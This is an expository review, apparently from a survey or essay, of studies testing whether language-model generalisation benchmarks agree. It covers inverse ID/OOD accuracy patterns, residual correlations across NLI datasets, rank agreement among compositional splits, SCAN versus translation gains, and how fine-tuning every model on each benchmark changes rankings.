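In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that higher in-distribution accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. In-distribution accuracy varied little between versions, but the pattern became obvious when they used a method that produces more varied classifiers. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together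 after the same number of passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They found inverse patterns, to different extents, in four of five other datasets.

Relying more on spurious correlations, such as the ones HANS targets, can make a model score higher on one test and lower on another. Teney and colleagues mention an experiment in which BERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds had similar accuracy on MultiNLI but very different accuracy on HANS.

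Good results on one dataset can also predict good results on another without the reverse being true. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), classifiers trained on one dataset to recognise AI-written text did much worse on a second dataset. Classifiers trained on the second dataset did about as well on the first as on test data from the second, possibly because their training data were more varied.

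### Correlating what is left over

Two OOD scores can correlate because both rise with in-distribution accuracy, even if the tests have nothing else in common. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabulary grow with age.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni and colleagues used partial correlation to remove this effect. They saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning and tested each one on every dataset.

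1. For each OOD test, they fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's OOD score from its in-distribution score.
2. They subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. The difference, called the residual, shows how much better or worse the checkpoint did than its in-distribution score would suggest.
3. They correlated the residuals for one OOD test with the residuals for another.

The table works this out for four invented checkpoints and two OOD tests, A and B, with a straight line as the fitted curve.

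| In-distribution | A, actual | A, predicted | A, residual | B, actual | B, predicted | B, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 52% | +2 | 52% | 55% | −3 |
| 70% | 56% | 58% | −2 | 68% | 63% | +5 |
| 80% | 62% | 64% | −2 | 70% | 71% | −1 |
| 90% | 72% | 70% | +2 | 78% | 79% | −1 |

Checkpoints that scored higher on A also tended to score higher on B, with a correlation of 0.85 between the actual scores. But checkpoints that did better than expected on A tended to do worse than expected on B, with a correlation of −0.67 between the residuals.

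### Eight datasets for the same task

Boglioni and colleagues applied this method to natural language inference. They fine-tuned four OPT models and three OLMo2 models on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI, then tested them on the other dataset and six more. They removed the neutral examples, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The table shows the accuracy of the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

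| Test | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | many genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | general inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | items that defeat three shortcuts | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | items written to fool a model | 53.0% | 65.4% |
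| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | similar wording, often with a different meaning | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B appears to generalise well when tested only on MultiNLI, but appears to have learned nothing useful when tested only on PAWS. The choice of test also affects which model looks better, since OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail but trails by 20 on PAWS.

The partial correlations showed no general pattern. Two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Correlations were not stronger for larger models, and training on SNLI or MultiNLI made little difference. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that researchers need several OOD tests to support a claim about a model's generalisation.

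The accuracy table supports this conclusion better than the partial correlations do. OPT 30B was close to 50% on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI, so the small changes in its accuracy on these tests during fine-tuning may be mostly noise, which wouldn't correlate consistently with anything. The method also compares checkpoints of a single model, so two tests could rank different models in the same order and still have unrelated residuals within each training run.

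The experiments cover only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and contamination remains possible.

### Do compositional tests rank models alike?

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes compared six types of model, including T5 and BART (another pretrained Transformer), by training or fine-tuning them on 18 splits of four datasets. SCAN and COGS are synthetic, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider (another set of database questions).

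To compare two splits, they used a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether both splits put the same model ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ measures how similarly two test splits rank the same models. Six models form 15 pairs. If the splits order nine pairs the same way and six the opposite way, τ is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical.

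| Splits compared | Average τ |
|---|---|
| A split with itself, using different random seeds | 0.76 |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |
| Both from datasets written by people | 0.54 |
| Both from synthetic datasets | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different kinds of split | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same kind of split | 0.32 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |

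Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached a τ of 0.7. The low figure for length splits is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that productivity is one ability. A recurrent network slightly beat T5 on SCAN's length split, 15.3% to 14.1%, but T5 was far ahead on GeoQuery's, 41.1% to 18.5%. Even two pretrained models could differ widely, with T5 scoring 95.0% on SCAN's "jump" split and BART 0.4%, though BART did well on GeoQuery.

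Six models is a small sample for a rank correlation, and most of them scored close to zero on several SCAN splits, so their ranking on those splits means little. Sun and colleagues did check whether very hard or very easy splits agreed less than others and found no relation (r = 0.026).

The closer agreement between human-written datasets isn't clear evidence of a shared compositional ability either. One of the highest values, 0.84, was between GeoQuery's random split and a compositional split of Spider. A random split hardly tests compositional generalisation, so the two probably agree because some models are better at this kind of task in general. Boglioni and colleagues note that this study did not control for in-distribution performance or the size of the pretrained models.

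The choice of words also affected the rankings. When Sun and colleagues replaced some words with invented strings, the rankings on the original and altered versions of a split agreed with a τ of only 0.23 to 0.69. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* takes the disagreement as evidence that at least some of these benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. It recommends identifying the other variables that affect scores and controlling for them when comparing models, since removing them from the data has not been enough.

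### From SCAN to translation

If SCAN measures something useful, changes that improve a model's SCAN score should also help with real text. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) modified a Transformer in several ways to improve its SCAN score, then trained each version to translate. Each modified version has a gate that controls how much the attention mechanism contributes, and three have a further change. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

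| Version | SCAN "jump" | German to English (BLEU) | English to and from Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 3.4% | 34.64 | baseline |
| Gate | 17.2% | 34.28 | mostly similar |
| Gate, convolutions instead of attention | 25.7% | 33.44 | mixed |
| Gate, attention only to nearby words | 33.6% | 34.32 | worse in all four directions |
| Gate, learned preference for certain distances | 43.0% | 34.66 | better in all four directions |

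The large gains on SCAN brought no real improvement for German, which had plenty of training data. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little, the last version improved BLEU by 3.6% to 13.1%. These are relative gains on very low scores. The largest was from 4.43 to 5.01.

Chaabouni and colleagues also built a test that resembles the "jump" split but uses real sentences. French puts some adjectives after the noun ("réponse spécifique") and others before it ("nouvelle réponse"). In the training data, the English noun "response" appeared with only one adjective, "specific". The test contained phrases such as "new response", where the adjective takes the other position in French. The last version produced 14% more translations with both the right noun and the right adjective than the ordinary Transformer did.

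The researchers conclude that the generalisation SCAN tests is useful when training data are scarce or differ from the test data. The version restricted to nearby words is a counterexample, because it was ten times as accurate as the ordinary Transformer on "jump" but worse at translating Nepali and Sinhala. The researchers also chose the last version for their main tests because its German translation had not become worse. Gains on SCAN can therefore accompany better translation, but they don't predict it.

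### Long texts and facts that have to be combined

Newer comparisons of synthetic and realistic tests use long inputs. In needle in a haystack, a popular synthetic test, the model must find a sentence hidden in a long text. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic tests with more realistic tasks, such as summarising legal documents, for 35 models with inputs of 128,000 tokens. No synthetic test had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks.

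Most models scored close to either 100% or zero on the original needle test, so it could not separate the good models from each other. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o both got 100%, but they scored 2.9 and 44.3 when they had to write answers with citations. Synthetic tests with several similar needles were better predictors, and so were questions whose answers lie among related Wikipedia passages. *CoPE* (2026) also reports near-perfect scores for every method on some synthetic tests, despite clear differences on realistic ones.

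But Yen and colleagues found that realistic tasks don't always agree with each other either. In-context learning from many examples, for instance, correlated poorly with the other categories. The disagreement is thus not just a fault of synthetic data. (Many of these models had trained on long texts, so the results concern long inputs in general more than length generalisation.)

Training on synthetic data can help with real questions. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Phi models on rule-generated questions that require combining several facts. The models improved on every real-world benchmark in the study, though training on real questions worked better. The paper notes that the models may have become better at combining facts they had memorised without learning a general skill.

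### Giving every model the same practice

Results on different tests may also disagree because some models were trained more than others on a particular kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination, in which the training data includes the test questions themselves. For example, a developer can raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test by adding many other multiple-choice questions to the training data.

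In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models on each benchmark's training data before testing them. Across 24 benchmarks, the average correlation between model rankings (τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) used a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set to bring the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

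Unequal practice thus seems to explain much of the disagreement between ordinary benchmarks. Fine-tuning is a less suitable remedy for OOD tests, because training a model on data like the test items makes the test in-distribution. Agreement after fine-tuning also doesn't show that tests in one category measure the same ability, since a single number for each model accounted for nearly all the differences in scores even though the benchmarks covered different skills. Two compositional tests could therefore agree without measuring a specifically compositional ability. Their agreement would be evidence of one only if they agreed more with each other than with tests of other kinds.
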